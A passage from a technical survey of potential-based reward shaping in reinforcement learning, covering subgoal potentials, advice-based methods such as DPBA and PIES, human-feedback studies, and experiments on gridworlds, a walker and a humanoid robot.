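which multiplies the total reward for every move by k. Unless k is 1, it contains an extra multiple of the native reward and so is generally not a difference of potentials, but it still preserves the optimal policies because it stretches all differences between actions equally. Laud argues that a larger k makes these differences easier to detect. For a Q-learner, multiplying all rewards by k has the same effect on behaviour as dividing its initial estimates by k. Scaling can therefore drown out bad initial estimates, but it doesn't help with random moves, since it magnifies their effects too.

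### How good an estimate has to be

Knowing V* almost solves the task, since a designer who also knew where each action leads could compute the best policy from it. In practice, the designer therefore has to use an estimate of V* as the potential.

Suppose the estimate is Φ = V* + e, where e(s) is the error in state s. The expected total reward for one action becomes

Q*(s,a) − V*(s) + γE[e(s′)] − e(s).

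The error in the current state is the same for every action, so only differences between the errors of the possible next states can change how the actions rank. An estimate that is 10 too high in every state still ranks the actions correctly, except where an action can end the task, because the potential of a terminal state has to be zero.

In the corridor, one step of lookahead is enough if states 1 and 2 both have higher potentials than state 0 and the potential of state 1 is below 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The potentials 0, 1 and 2 used earlier meet these conditions, but they delayed a greedy Q-learner because it first had to correct the value of state 2. A short horizon only requires potentials that rank the next states correctly, while a Q-learner also benefits if the potentials have accurate magnitudes.

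Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, give a condition under which a potential speeds up value iteration, a planning method that repeatedly recalculates every state's value from a known model. When value iteration starts from zero, a potential reduces the number of rounds needed to guarantee a given accuracy if its largest error as an estimate of V* is smaller than the largest value of V*. Because the model is already known, this saves computation rather than experience. At γ = 0.99, reducing the largest initial error from 1 to 0.1 cuts the rounds needed for an accuracy of 0.01 from 459 to 230.

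Canonaco and colleagues point to learners that use policy-gradient methods, which make actions with high returns more likely. These methods often subtract an estimate of the state's value from each return to reduce noise, and the researchers prove that a potential has the same effect as this subtraction.

### Valuing only some states

Laud's first approximation assigns the exact native value to a few important states, the subgoals, and a low default value to all others. Suppose the designer knows only that state 2 of the corridor is worth 1, and gives states 0 and 1 a potential of zero. From state 0, one step of lookahead doesn't show which move is better. But two steps to the right total 0.81, while any two steps that begin with a left move total zero. Two steps are also enough in states 1 and 2, so this one value cuts the reward horizon from 3 to 2.

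Laud proves that a horizon of n suffices if a learner following the best policy is almost sure to be on a subgoal after n steps. If the learner is elsewhere at that point, the default value makes a good route look bad. Passing through a subgoal earlier doesn't help, because the learner loses the subgoal's potential when it leaves. The error, which must stay below ε, is γⁿ times the average amount by which the default undervalues the states where the learner ends up.

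Laud's second approximation does not need exact values. It gives each subgoal a potential above its true value and every other state a potential below its true value. The horizon is then n if the best policy always reaches a subgoal after exactly n steps and no policy with a wrong first move ever does. These conditions rarely hold exactly in a random environment, so Laud suggests meeting them as closely as the available knowledge allows.

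Exaggerated values can also lengthen the horizon. With zero potentials in states 0 and 1, any potential for state 2 between 0 and about 1.23 gives a horizon of 2. If state 2's potential is higher, a learner looking two steps ahead from there prefers to step back and return rather than finish, because finishing gives up the large potential that it would still hold after returning.

Both kinds of subgoal reward are differences of potentials, so badly chosen subgoals may reduce the gain in learning speed, but they don't change which policy is optimal under the native reward.

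### Fitting the rewards during training

Sometimes a designer can recognise good behaviour but can't assign it a number. In dynamic shaping, Laud's program learns the numbers while the learner trains.

One version learns a potential Φ, which starts at zero in every state. The designer chooses an amount Δ and supplies a rule that labels certain stretches of behaviour good (1), neutral (0) or bad (−1). After a labelled stretch of n steps from s₀ to s′, the program moves Φ(s′) towards the value for which γⁿΦ(s′) − Φ(s₀) equals Δ times the label. The rule must never label a route good if it leads back to its start, or the potentials could rise forever. If the potentials settle, the result is an ordinary potential-based reward, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Whether learning becomes faster depends on how soon the rule can label a move.

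The other version uses a progress estimator, a formula with a few adjustable parameters that scores every transition. Fitting two or three parameters takes much less experience than fitting one potential per state. But the formula is generally not a difference of potentials, so it can change the optimal policy. It usually shortens the horizon, though possibly for the wrong behaviour. Laud leaves out the estimator's rewards until the parameters have settled, which protects the learner from early errors in the fit but not from a formula that rewards bad behaviour.

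### Laud's gridworld

Laud tested the potentials on a 100 × 100 grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners, 198 steps apart. As in Ng and colleagues' grid world, moves sometimes went in a random direction and every step gave a reward of −1. The reward at the goal was about 645. The agent used ordinary Q-learning with γ = 0.99, and each learning curve was an average over 100 runs.

In the first experiment, Laud built potentials with reward horizons ranging from 1 to 198. States at every H-th distance from the start had their exact values, and the states in between had the lowest value in their region. From 1 to 10, each extra step of horizon slowed learning. At 198, the learner did hardly better than without shaping. The pattern was less regular between 100 and 150, where some learning curves crossed. Laud attributes this to the shape of the grid.

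The result matters because Q-learning, unlike Horizon-Learn, isn't designed to exploit the horizon. However, the result doesn't isolate the horizon's effect, because the potentials with shorter horizons also gave the learner more exact values, and so more of the solution.

The second experiment used scaled opportunity value, with initial Q-values drawn at random between −75 and 75. After two million actions, the learners with k = 1, 2 and 10 were all within a few hundred steps of the best performance, and a larger k made learning faster. The unshaped learner took about 19 million actions to find a policy that needed fewer than 5,000 steps.

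Laud then gave the learners less information by placing subgoals with exact values on diagonals 1, 4, 7 or 10 steps apart. All four spacings beat no shaping, and closer subgoals worked better. He also tested approximate subgoals by marking a path along the left and top walls and giving its states potentials up to ten times the highest true value. This violated most of the conditions in his theorem, but the learners still found good policies about as quickly as with exact values. When the subgoals were four steps apart, performance later dropped slightly, perhaps because the learner moved left to get back to the wall.

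He found that both methods were limited when the subgoals were spaced further apart. A random slip is then more likely to carry the learner past the next subgoal, after which the misleading default values dominate its feedback.

In the last gridworld experiment, the program learned a potential from the rule that moving up or right is good, with Δ = 35. The learner converged after about 800,000 actions, as fast as a learner in the first experiment with a horizon of about 12. When the rule covered only one of the two directions, convergence took about 3.5 million actions, as with a horizon of about 34. The full rule worked about as well as placing approximate subgoals in every state along the walls, and better than spacing them more widely. Nobody had to decide where to put subgoals or what they were worth.

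### A walking machine

Laud tested the progress estimator on a simulated walker with two round-footed legs joined by a bar. The walker moved by rocking sideways and swinging the free leg, and its motors were too weak to force it along a chosen path. The task was to walk as far as possible in about 60 seconds, which allowed about 30 decisions. The native reward was the length of each step, which is useful feedback but can encourage a long step that leaves the walker about to fall.

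The shaping reward penalised the difference between the walker's movements and two targets, one for how far it rocked and one for how far it swung its leg. Laud tried four pairs of targets, including one from a walker that he had already trained without shaping. He either kept the targets fixed or let the program adjust them during the first 500 episodes using the rule that scuffing the feet is bad. During those episodes, the walker acted at random and received no shaping rewards. The distances reached within 10,000 episodes, averaged over ten runs, were approximately:

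| Initial targets | Rocking (radians) | Leg swing (radians) | Distance, fixed targets | Distance, adjusted targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the trained walker | 0.15 | 1.02 | 12 m | 12 m |
| Small | 0.05 | 0.20 | 3 m | 11.5 m |
| Medium | 0.10 | 0.50 | 7 m | 11.5 m |
| Large | 0.30 | 1.20 | 12.5 m | 13 m |

Without shaping, the walker quickly reached 6 metres and then improved slowly to about 12. With the small fixed targets, it settled at half of those 6 metres, because it had quickly learned to take the small steps that earned the shaping reward. Adjusting the targets largely removed the damage, and in all four cases the walker passed 11 metres sooner than without shaping.

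A second test used a finer description of the walker's state, with 944,784 state-action pairs instead of 32,000, and made the motors unreliable. After 10,000 episodes, the walker with adjusted targets covered more than 10 metres, compared with less than 8 without shaping. By episode 2,000, it had already passed the best unshaped result.

To get this result, Laud had to divide the shaping reward by four. At full strength, a random bad outcome could bring such a large penalty that the learner wrongly abandoned a good action. In the gridworld, where the advice was exact, he had multiplied the shaping reward by up to ten, along with the native reward, and learning became faster. Scaling up imprecise advice on its own lets its errors outweigh the native reward.

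### Values from simpler and related tasks

Designers often find it easier to describe a simplified task than to assign a value to every state. A program can solve the simplified task and use its optimal values as potentials in the full task. Bahrpeyma cites Marthi's 2007 work as an early example.

Canonaco and colleagues did this for three Atari games. For Freeway, in which the player crosses a busy road, they removed the cars, leaving 177 states. For Qbert, in which the player colours tiles by jumping on them, they removed the enemies, leaving about 1.17 million states. For Venture, a treasure hunt, they kept only the problem of finding the doors to the treasure rooms.

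They trained a simple neural network on the games' memory contents, with and without the potentials, and compared it with a standard network that learned from the screen. In Freeway, the potentials sped up learning, but the simple network fell short of the standard one. In Qbert, the simple network with potentials matched the standard network using about a quarter of the experience. In Venture, where rewards are hardest to find, it did much better than both the standard network and the simple network without potentials.

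A simplified task can also leave out something essential. The monsters inside Venture's treasure rooms are so aggressive that the shortest safe route depends on where they are. Canonaco and colleagues expected that potentials ignoring the monsters would mislead the learner, so they let it learn the rooms on its own.

Zou and colleagues instead trained a network on many versions of a task and used its value estimates as potentials in new versions. In one task, CartPole, the learner balances a pole on a moving cart. On 40 new pole lengths, learners with these potentials typically reached the maximum score after 4 updates, compared with 8 for learners that started from the same network but had no shaping. The potentials also helped new learners that controlled the cart in a different way, for which the old network's action values were useless. These comparisons don't count the training on the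 earlier tasks, so the method makes most sense when many similar tasks are still to be learned.

### Values from demonstrations and records

Using an expert's value estimates as a substitute for V* can slow learning. In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots with rewards inferred from an expert's behaviour and used the expert's value estimates as a potential. The potential helped one of the four robots and hindered the other three. They suggest this happened because the estimates are accurate only in states the expert visits, while a beginner spends its early training elsewhere.

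Sapora and colleagues got better results by searching directly for a potential that makes training fast. An evolutionary search tried 64 variants in each of 300 generations and trained a new learner with every variant, at least for the first part of its training. That is 19,200 training runs, so the search is practical only where simulation takes little compute. The potentials it found still helped when the robots' limbs had different lengths.

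A demonstration can also supply a potential without any value estimates. *D-Shape* (Wang, Warnell and Stone, 2023) uses a single recorded sequence of states, which could come from a poor performance. At each step, the learner's target is the next recorded state, and the potential is minus the distance to it. The target becomes part of the learner's state, but the native reward does not depend on it, so following a bad demonstration never becomes optimal. In grid worlds, learners found the best policy even with poor demonstrations, and needed less experience than learners without demonstrations. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) uses a similar proof for robots. A program searches for a formula for the potential and fits its parameters to a few demonstrations.

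Recorded behaviour can mislead when the demonstrator knew something the learner can't observe. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* describes a robot that is either stable or unstable. The learner could achieve at best a value of 5.5 when stable and 5.0 when unstable. The value estimated from records of a skilled demonstrator who can sense the right step size is 10 for both states. The estimates from an incompetent demonstrator's records are −42 when stable and −23 when unstable, so a potential based on them would penalise becoming stable.

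The paper's method instead calculates an upper limit for each state's value by assuming any action the demonstrator didn't take might have brought the best possible result. For the robot, the limits of 9.5 and 9.0 are both far too high, but their difference of 0.5 is correct. The paper proves that potentials that stay between V* and the maximum possible return improve the regret bound of a particular optimistic Q-learner. For actions the potential can rule out, the bound grows with the fifth power of the episode length instead of the sixth.

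In one simulation, a demonstrator crossed a lava field by a risky route, but only when there was no wind. The learner couldn't sense the wind, so potentials taken directly from the demonstrator's results drew it towards this route and slowed its learning. With the upper limits, it quickly learned the safe route. In an empty grid, the upper limits did no better than the simpler potentials.

Estimating V* is still difficult in newer applications. For tasks with safety rules, *RECREG* (2026) builds potentials based on the shortest path through an automaton, a small model that tracks whether the learner is following the rules. In one test, these potentials made training slightly less stable, and the learner settled on a suboptimal policy, while a different shaping reward led to the optimal one.

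*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) applies the idea to mathematical proofs that the program Lean checks step by step. Ideally, the potential would rise with V, the value of a partial proof, so that each valid step brings a reward and the first error a penalty. Because V is unknown, the paper uses this potential only as a model of good feedback and claims no guarantee from it. Using even a poor estimate of V as the potential would preserve the optimal policies, but feedback that only resembles a difference of potentials might not.

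## Advice from people and other teachers that has no potential form

A designer often has to work with feedback that isn't a difference of potentials. Someone watching a learner can say "good" or "wrong" about a move long before they could assign a number to every state. Another program or a language model can do the same. These comments are about actions, not the states that a potential describes.

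Suppose a teacher watching the corridor says "good" when the learner steps from 1 to 2, and the designer wants to turn this into a shaping reward of 1. If all other states have a potential of zero and γ is 0.9, state 2 needs a potential of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. But then stepping back from 2 or finishing from 2 gives a shaping reward of about −1.11, although the teacher commented on neither move. If the teacher praises every step to the right and ignores every step to the left, no potential over states fits. The bonus of 0.5 failed the two-route test for the same reason.

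Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, set three requirements for a method that uses such advice. The method should accept any reward function as advice, keep the optimal policy unchanged even when the advice is bad, and speed up learning when the advice is good. They call advice good if one would expect it to help, for instance because it rewards optimal actions more often than other actions.

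### Potentials for actions

In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan assigned potentials to pairs of a state and an action. The shaping reward becomes

F = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a),

where a′ is the action the learner takes next. A teacher can now single out an action. The shaping rewards still telescope, but after taking action a in state s they add up to −Φ(s,a), which can differ between the actions in s. The actions may therefore rank differently in the shaped task.

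For example, suppose every right move in the corridor has a potential of 0.5 and every left move has a potential of zero. For a learner that already goes straight to the goal, finishing from state 2 is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in the shaped task, while stepping left is worth 0.81, so the learner would turn around. To prevent this, it has to add the potential back when choosing an action, by taking the one with the highest Q(s,a) + Φ(s,a).

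With this correction, the potential works as an initial guess, as it does for states. The learner favours the recommended actions at first, and experience gradually overrides the advice.

It is still hard to express a particular reward this way. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) describes an expert who wants to encourage one action in one state. The expert gives this pair a potential of 1 and every other pair a potential of 0. Without discounting, the learner receives 0 − 1 = −1 for doing what the expert wanted. To make this reward positive, the expert would have to raise the potentials of the pairs that come next, which requires knowing where the action leads.

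### Learning a potential from the advice

Harutyunyan and colleagues had the program work out the potentials itself. Their method, dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), accepts any advice reward R_adv(s,a). Alongside its Q-values, the program learns a second set of estimates, Φ, using the negative of the advice as the reward:

Φ(s,a) ← Φ(s,a) + β [ −R_adv(s,a) + γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) ],

where β is a learning rate. Once these estimates settle, the bracket is zero on average. This means that γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a), which is the shaping reward, equals R_adv(s,a) on average. The learner receives the teacher's reward in the form of a difference of potentials.

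Because Φ changes during training, Harutyunyan and colleagues extended the theorem on changing potentials to cover potentials that depend on actions as well as states. They added up the shaping rewards from the first step of training and got −Φ₀(s,a), where Φ₀ is the initial potential. If Φ₀ is zero everywhere, no correction seems necessary, and the learner can choose the action with the highest Q-value.

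They first tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners and advice of 1 for every move right or down. When they added the advice directly to the native reward, the learner got worse over 100 episodes because it found ways to collect the advice without finishing. If walls stop the learner, pushing against one forever gives a discounted advice total of 100 at γ = 0.99, compared with about 32 for the shortest route. With DPBA, the learner found good routes much sooner than a learner without advice.

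In a second test, the learner had to balance a pole on a cart, and the advice was 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole leaned. Over 50 runs, DPBA did better than four alternatives, including the plain bonus, and balanced the pole reliably after about 30 episodes. But the advice was good in both tests.

### The missing correction

Behboudian and colleagues found a mistake in the proof. The sum starts at the first step of training, but a learner at a later time t has to compare actions by the rewards still to come. From that point on, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ_t(s,a), so for any later policy

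Q_shaped(s,a) = Q_native(s,a) − Φ_t(s,a).

Adding back the initial potential is correct only for the learner's first action. This makes no difference when potentials are defined over states, because Φ_t(s) is the same for every action in s, but when they are defined over actions, the learner has to add back the current potential, which is no longer zero.

The flaw also follows from the property that made DPBA attractive, which is that the shaping reward equals the advice on average once Φ has settled. The learner is then training on the native reward plus the advice, so advice that would change the best policy as a plain bonus can also change it under DPBA. In the corridor, advice of 0.5 for every right move would again make looping beside the goal the best policy. The good results on the 20 × 20 grid don't contradict this, because that learner trained for only 100 episodes with a shrinking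 learning rate, and its estimates may never have settled.

Behboudian and colleagues tested the flaw on a 2 × 2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, γ = 0.3 and at most 100 steps per episode. The bad teacher gave a reward of 1 for moves away from the goal, which is enough to change the best policy. From a square next to the goal, finishing is worth 1, while stepping away and back forever is worth 1 + 0.09 + 0.0081 + …, or about 1.10. Averaged over 50 runs, learners with DPBA learned a suboptimal policy. Raising the initial exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5 didn't help. Learners that added back the current potential found the best policy.

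When a good teacher rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected learner also found the best policy, but more slowly than a learner without advice. The reason becomes clear if we write S = Q + Φ for the quantity the corrected learner uses to choose actions. Adding its two updates together gives

change in S(s,a) = α [ r + γS(s′,a′) − S(s,a) ] + β [ −R_adv(s,a) + γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) ].

The first part is ordinary Sarsa on the native task. The second part contains all the advice, but with a minus sign. Since Φ starts at zero, rewarding an action makes it look worse at first.

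Suppose the advice for an action is 1, and the native reward and the values of the next step are all zero. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the rates Behboudian and colleagues used in this test, S is −0.1 after the first try and −0.17 after the second. An untried action still has a value of 0, so a greedy learner avoids the action its teacher just recommended. The effect disappears once Φ has settled, but by then the advice no longer influences the learner.

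### Leaving the reward alone

Behboudian and colleagues proposed policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which keeps the advice out of the reward. The learner estimates its Q-values from native rewards only. It learns Φ separately, in the same way as DPBA, and takes the action with the highest

Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a).

Φ estimates the negative of all future advice rewards, so subtracting it favours actions that lead to more of them. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero.

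From then on, the learner is an ordinary Sarsa learner. It converges to the optimal policy under the same conditions as a Q-learner, as long as it also explores less over time, so bad advice affects its early estimates only temporarily.

On the 2 × 2 grid, learners using PIES found the best policy despite the bad teacher. With the good teacher, they learned slightly faster than learners without advice, who needed only a few episodes anyway. The gains from good advice were clearer on the 20 × 20 grid (averaged over 50 runs) and in the pole-balancing task (averaged over 30). In both tasks, PIES also did better than the corrected version of DPBA. Behboudian and colleagues left the original DPBA, the version that had sped up learning, out of these comparisons, and they tested bad advice only on the smallest grid.

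They conclude that PIES meets all three requirements. It clearly accepts any advice and preserves the optimal policy. The evidence on speed is less convincing, because they set C according to the quality of the advice. On the 2 × 2 grid, they used C = 5 for the bad teacher and C = 50 for the good one, which gave the good advice 8.5 times the total weight over all episodes (25.5 versus 3). A user may not know whether their advice is good, and one who knew it was bad could ignore it.

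The guarantee holds for any C, so a poor choice can cause a considerable delay but doesn't change the final policy. Suppose a teacher in the corridor gives 1 for every left move, and the learner already knows the optimal native Q-values. In state 0, going left forever is worth 10 in advice, while going right once and then left forever is worth 9. The native value of going right is only 0.081 higher than that of going left, so the learner goes left until ξ drops below 0.081. This takes until episode 47 with C = 50, and until episode 6 with C = 5.

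In practice the learner would also have to discover the native values during this time. Sarsa estimates the value of the learner's current policy, so even a good move gets a low estimate if the learner usually makes bad moves after it.

A method could meet all three requirements despite this delay, even if bad advice wasted most of the training. The requirement to keep the optimal policy concerns only the policy the learner finally learns, and the requirement on speed applies only to good advice.

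A fixed schedule can also end useful guidance too soon, as it did when Forbes, Wang and colleagues used a variant of PIES in Montezuma's Revenge.

A program could instead adjust the weight according to how well the learner is doing. Bahrpeyma describes a 2020 method by Hu and colleagues that tunes the weight of the shaping rewards by their effect on the native return. In their tests, it used helpful shaping and learned to ignore harmful shaping. However, the method adds a second optimisation problem, and there is no proof that it preserves the optimal policy. None of the dynamic reward shaping methods that Bahrpeyma classified both chooses its shaping rewards by measured return and preserves the optimal policy exactly, though he says nothing in the theory rules this out.

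### What a teacher means by "good"

DPBA and PIES both assume that advice is a fixed function of state and action. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people give feedback this way. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. After each step, participants rated the dog on a scale from −50 to 50, with labels for punishments such as scolding and rewards such as treats.

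The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds, a "bad" dog crossed the forbidden squares, an "alright" dog avoided them by a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The participants rated its first step as follows:

| Behaviour in earlier rounds | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
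| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

So people tended to praise a step if the dog had behaved badly before, and to criticise the same step otherwise. No fixed function of the state and the action can describe such feedback.

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest treating it as an advantage, the difference between the value of an action and the average value of what the learner currently does:

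A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

Here Q and V are values under the learner's current policy. A mediocre action has a positive advantage while the learner performs poorly and a negative one after it has improved. This would also explain why teachers give less praise over time, since the advantage of an action falls to zero once the learner always takes it.

The ratings fit this account only partly. For a dog that always takes the detour, taking it again has an advantage of zero, and the advantage should be lowest for the good dog. Yet the alright dog received the lowest average rating, although the difference from the good dog was not statistically significant. The experiment clearly shows that feedback depends on earlier behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that people rate advantages.

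Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, distinguish four points at which advice can enter learning: the reward, the value estimates, the policy, and the choice of an action. DPBA puts it into the reward, and PIES uses it to choose actions. Other methods for human feedback differ mainly in what they take the feedback to mean:

| Method | Meaning of the feedback | What the teacher has to do |
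|---|---|---|
| Adding it to the reward | A reward to collect over time | Avoid rewarding loops |
| TAMER | The long-term worth of an action | Keep to the same standard |
| Policy shaping | A label, right or wrong | Be right more often than wrong |
| COACH | An advantage | Compare each action with the learner's current behaviour |

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, learns to predict the teacher's feedback and takes the action with the highest prediction. It looks no further ahead, on the assumption that the teacher has already considered the consequences. Because it doesn't add up praise over time, it avoids the problem of loops. If a teacher in the corridor praises every step to the right, the learner goes right in every state and finishes. But if the teacher stops praising a move that the learner has mastered, the predicted feedback falls and the learner may abandon the move.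 MacGlashan and colleagues describe such a case with a robot.

Policy shaping, introduced by Griffith and colleagues in 2013, treats each comment as evidence about whether an action is right. Suppose a teacher labels actions correctly 80% of the time, an action starts with even odds of being right, and it has received two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action is right is 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94%. An occasional error does little harm because further labels outweigh it. But this calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If a teacher repeatedly praises a mediocre action because it is better than what came before, the learner becomes more certain that the action is right.

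COACH, by MacGlashan and colleagues, changes the policy directly, making an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, in proportion to its size. Many standard algorithms do the same with an estimated advantage, so if the feedback equals the action's advantage on average, COACH converges to a policy that no small change can improve. To give such feedback, a teacher has to know how the learner currently behaves, which people can only estimate by watching it.

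Human feedback also arrives late, because people react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge. MacGlashan and colleagues worked with a robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it would have made 6 to 24 more decisions before the feedback arrived. Their program therefore applied the feedback to the action taken a set number of steps earlier and spread it over the actions before that. The robot learned five behaviours this way.

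### When the learner doesn't know which kind of feedback it has

Teachers rarely explain what their feedback means. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) therefore looked for one algorithm that works with three kinds of feedback: the native reward of each step, a label of 1 for correct actions and 0 for others, and the advantage.

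COACH can settle on a suboptimal policy because it treats the discount factor γ as 1. E-COACH, a modified version, multiplies the feedback at step t by γᵗ. It provably converges with all three kinds of feedback, as long as the teacher is consistent. With native rewards, however, it may converge to a local optimum instead of the best policy.

E-COACH adds up labels over time like rewards, and the proof for labels also assumes that a learner following the teacher's policy receives 1 on every step forever. In the corridor, reaching the goal ends the task, so with labels of 1 for right moves, as with the bonus of 0.5, a learner collects the most by never finishing. A label of −1 for wrong moves would remove the problem here, because the learner would then lose more than it gains on each lap.

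### Teachers who are inconsistent

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, used recordings of 50 people who had each guided learners in three video games by giving continuous scores between −1 and 1, for 5 minutes in one game and 10 minutes in each of the others. They found that the same person gave very different scores to nearly identical stretches of behaviour at least 100 time steps apart. They suggest that people reward exploration at first but later expect progress.

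This evidence consists of plots and selected examples, so it can't distinguish a change of standard from fatigue or inattention. The virtual dog experiment is stronger evidence that standards change, because the researchers controlled the dog's behaviour.

To reduce the inconsistency, Ji and Chen compare scores only within windows of ten consecutive stretches, or about five seconds, during which a person's standard should stay much the same. Each window provides 45 pairs. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the full range, the program counts them as a tie. It then trains a reward model on these comparisons, and the model continues to guide the learner after the person has left.

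With the 15 participants who had done best in cognitive tests, this worked better in all three games than training a model to predict the raw scores. With all 50, it did slightly worse in one game. Ji and Chen then trained a separate model for each person and had the 50 models vote on every pair. Voting gave the best results overall, and in two of the games it beat rewards designed by experts. It worked about as well with all 50 participants as with the best 15.

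Feedback can be consistent without being faithful to the native task, as with the corridor's bonus of 0.5. Ji and Chen combine the human scores directly with the native reward while people are giving feedback, and they don't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. Their learners did well in these games after at most an hour of training, but a learner may discover a harmful loop much later.

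Differences in ratings can also reflect what people want. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants rated recorded behaviour and often gave different ratings to recordings with similar native returns. The paper describes this as a strength of human feedback, which can capture preferences missing from the native reward. But if the native reward defines success, a learner that follows those preferences may learn a worse policy. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether a person has made a mistake or the task description is incomplete.

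*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that estimates how reliable each of several teachers is and asks for feedback on the actions it is most uncertain about. The method learned considerably faster, especially in deterministic tasks, but the feedback was simulated. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* warns that methods tested only on simulated feedback may fail with real people. Independent errors average out as a program collects more feedback, but if all the teachers raise their standards as the learner improves, asking more teachers won't remove the error.

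## Learning speed measured while the guarantee holds

People give inconsistent feedback, but a program can compute a potential for every state from a map or a formula. Such a potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but its effect on how much experience a neural network needs varies widely. The same kind of potential can speed up learning in one task and slow it down in another.

### A humanoid that learns to run

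Most early tests of potentials used small grids or simple balancing tasks and found that learning became much faster. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) tested them on a simulated humanoid robot with ten leg joints to control. The original reward was mainly for matching a commanded speed and turning rate. The researchers added three hints: stay upright, keep the body 0.6 metres above the ground, and keep the legs symmetrical. They gave these either as direct rewards at every step or as potentials, which reward only changes in how well the robot follows the hints.

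The robot learned only slightly faster with the potentials than without hints. Its final return varied less across the ten training runs, though, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct rewards and 2.025 without hints. The potentials were also much easier to tune. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each hint from a tenth to ten times its normal value, the native return changed far less with potentials than with direct rewards. At high weights, the directly rewarded robot followed the hints but ran worse.

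They left the discount factor out of the shaping reward because training was less stable with it. Their formula, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), equals the correct potential-based reward plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′). At γ = 0.99, the robot therefore received an extra reward on every step equal to a hundredth of the next state's potential, so the guarantee no longer held exactly.

### Two distances to the same goal

Khabibullaev and Dandekar used the exact formula in 160 training runs of PPO. They registered the conditions, measurements and tests of each experiment before running it, so they couldn't pick the most favorable comparison afterwards.

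The learner had to cross a 9 × 9 grid from one corner to the opposite one. The way was blocked by a wall with a single opening in one task and by a line of lava with a single gap in the other. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. The map changed in every episode, and the time limit was 324 steps. The learner had no memory and saw only 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 squares of the grid.

One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other was minus the length of the shortest open path. The program computed both from the full map, which the learner never saw, and scaled them to rise from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. The guarantee still applies, because the shaping rewards telescope along every route regardless of what the learner can see. The program did not set the potentials to zero at the time limit, but discounting reduces the leftover term to about 4%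 of the final potential.

As a control, some learners received a bonus for every increase in the straight-line potential and no penalty for decreases. The table shows the area under the success curve, which is the average success rate over all of training. The number in brackets is how many of the ten runs never learned the task.

| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Plain bonus |
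|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 (1) | 0.45 (3) | 0.84 (0) | 0.00 (10) |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 (2) | 0.45 (1) | 0.79 (0) | not tested |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 (0) | 0.90 (0) | 0.88 (0) | 0.00 (10) |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 (0) | 0.82 (0) | 0.65 (3) | not tested |

In the lava task with the wider view, the shortest-path potential beat the straight-line one (p = 0.014, corrected for multiple comparisons). Its advantage over no shaping was borderline (p = 0.0499), but the evidence for it was stronger with the narrower view (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference in the lava task.

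Unshaped learners failed in the lava task mainly because they couldn't find the gap. In the five runs examined more closely, 88% of the episodes that ran out of time ended before the learner crossed the lava. The shortest path leads through the gap, while the straight line often leads into the lava. With the wider view, 23% of episodes using the straight-line potential ran out of time on the near side of the lava, compared with 6% of those using the shortest-path potential.

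The shortest-path potential also reveals more of the solution, because it depends on where the gap is. The study did not include learners that received this distance as an observation instead of a reward, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the information itself.

None of the 20 runs with the plain bonus learned anything useful, although the bonus used the same distances as the straight-line potential. The learners moved in loops in almost every episode. In an episode that ran out of time, they collected about 11 in bonuses before discounting, while learners with the potential collected 2.05 to 2.50 in shaping rewards.

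### Why early learners stepped into the lava

At first, more episodes ended in the lava with the potentials than without shaping. During the first 500,000 steps with the wider view, 22.5% of episodes ended in the lava without shaping, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. With the narrower view, the figures were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%.

This follows partly from the rule that terminal states must have a potential of zero. All other potentials in this study were negative, so falling into the lava raised the learner's potential to the same level as reaching the goal. Halfway to the goal, where the potential is −0.5, a step into the lava brings a shaping reward of

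0.99 × 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5.

The straight-line distance from start to goal is about 8.5 squares, so a step directly towards the goal raises the potential from −0.5 to about −0.38. The shaping reward for that step is 0.99 × (−0.38) + 0.5, or about 0.12.

Dying is still never the best choice, because the shaping rewards on the way to the goal also total 0.5 after discounting. But a learner that dies gets its 0.5 at once, and early in training it hasn't yet learned that the other routes are worth as much.

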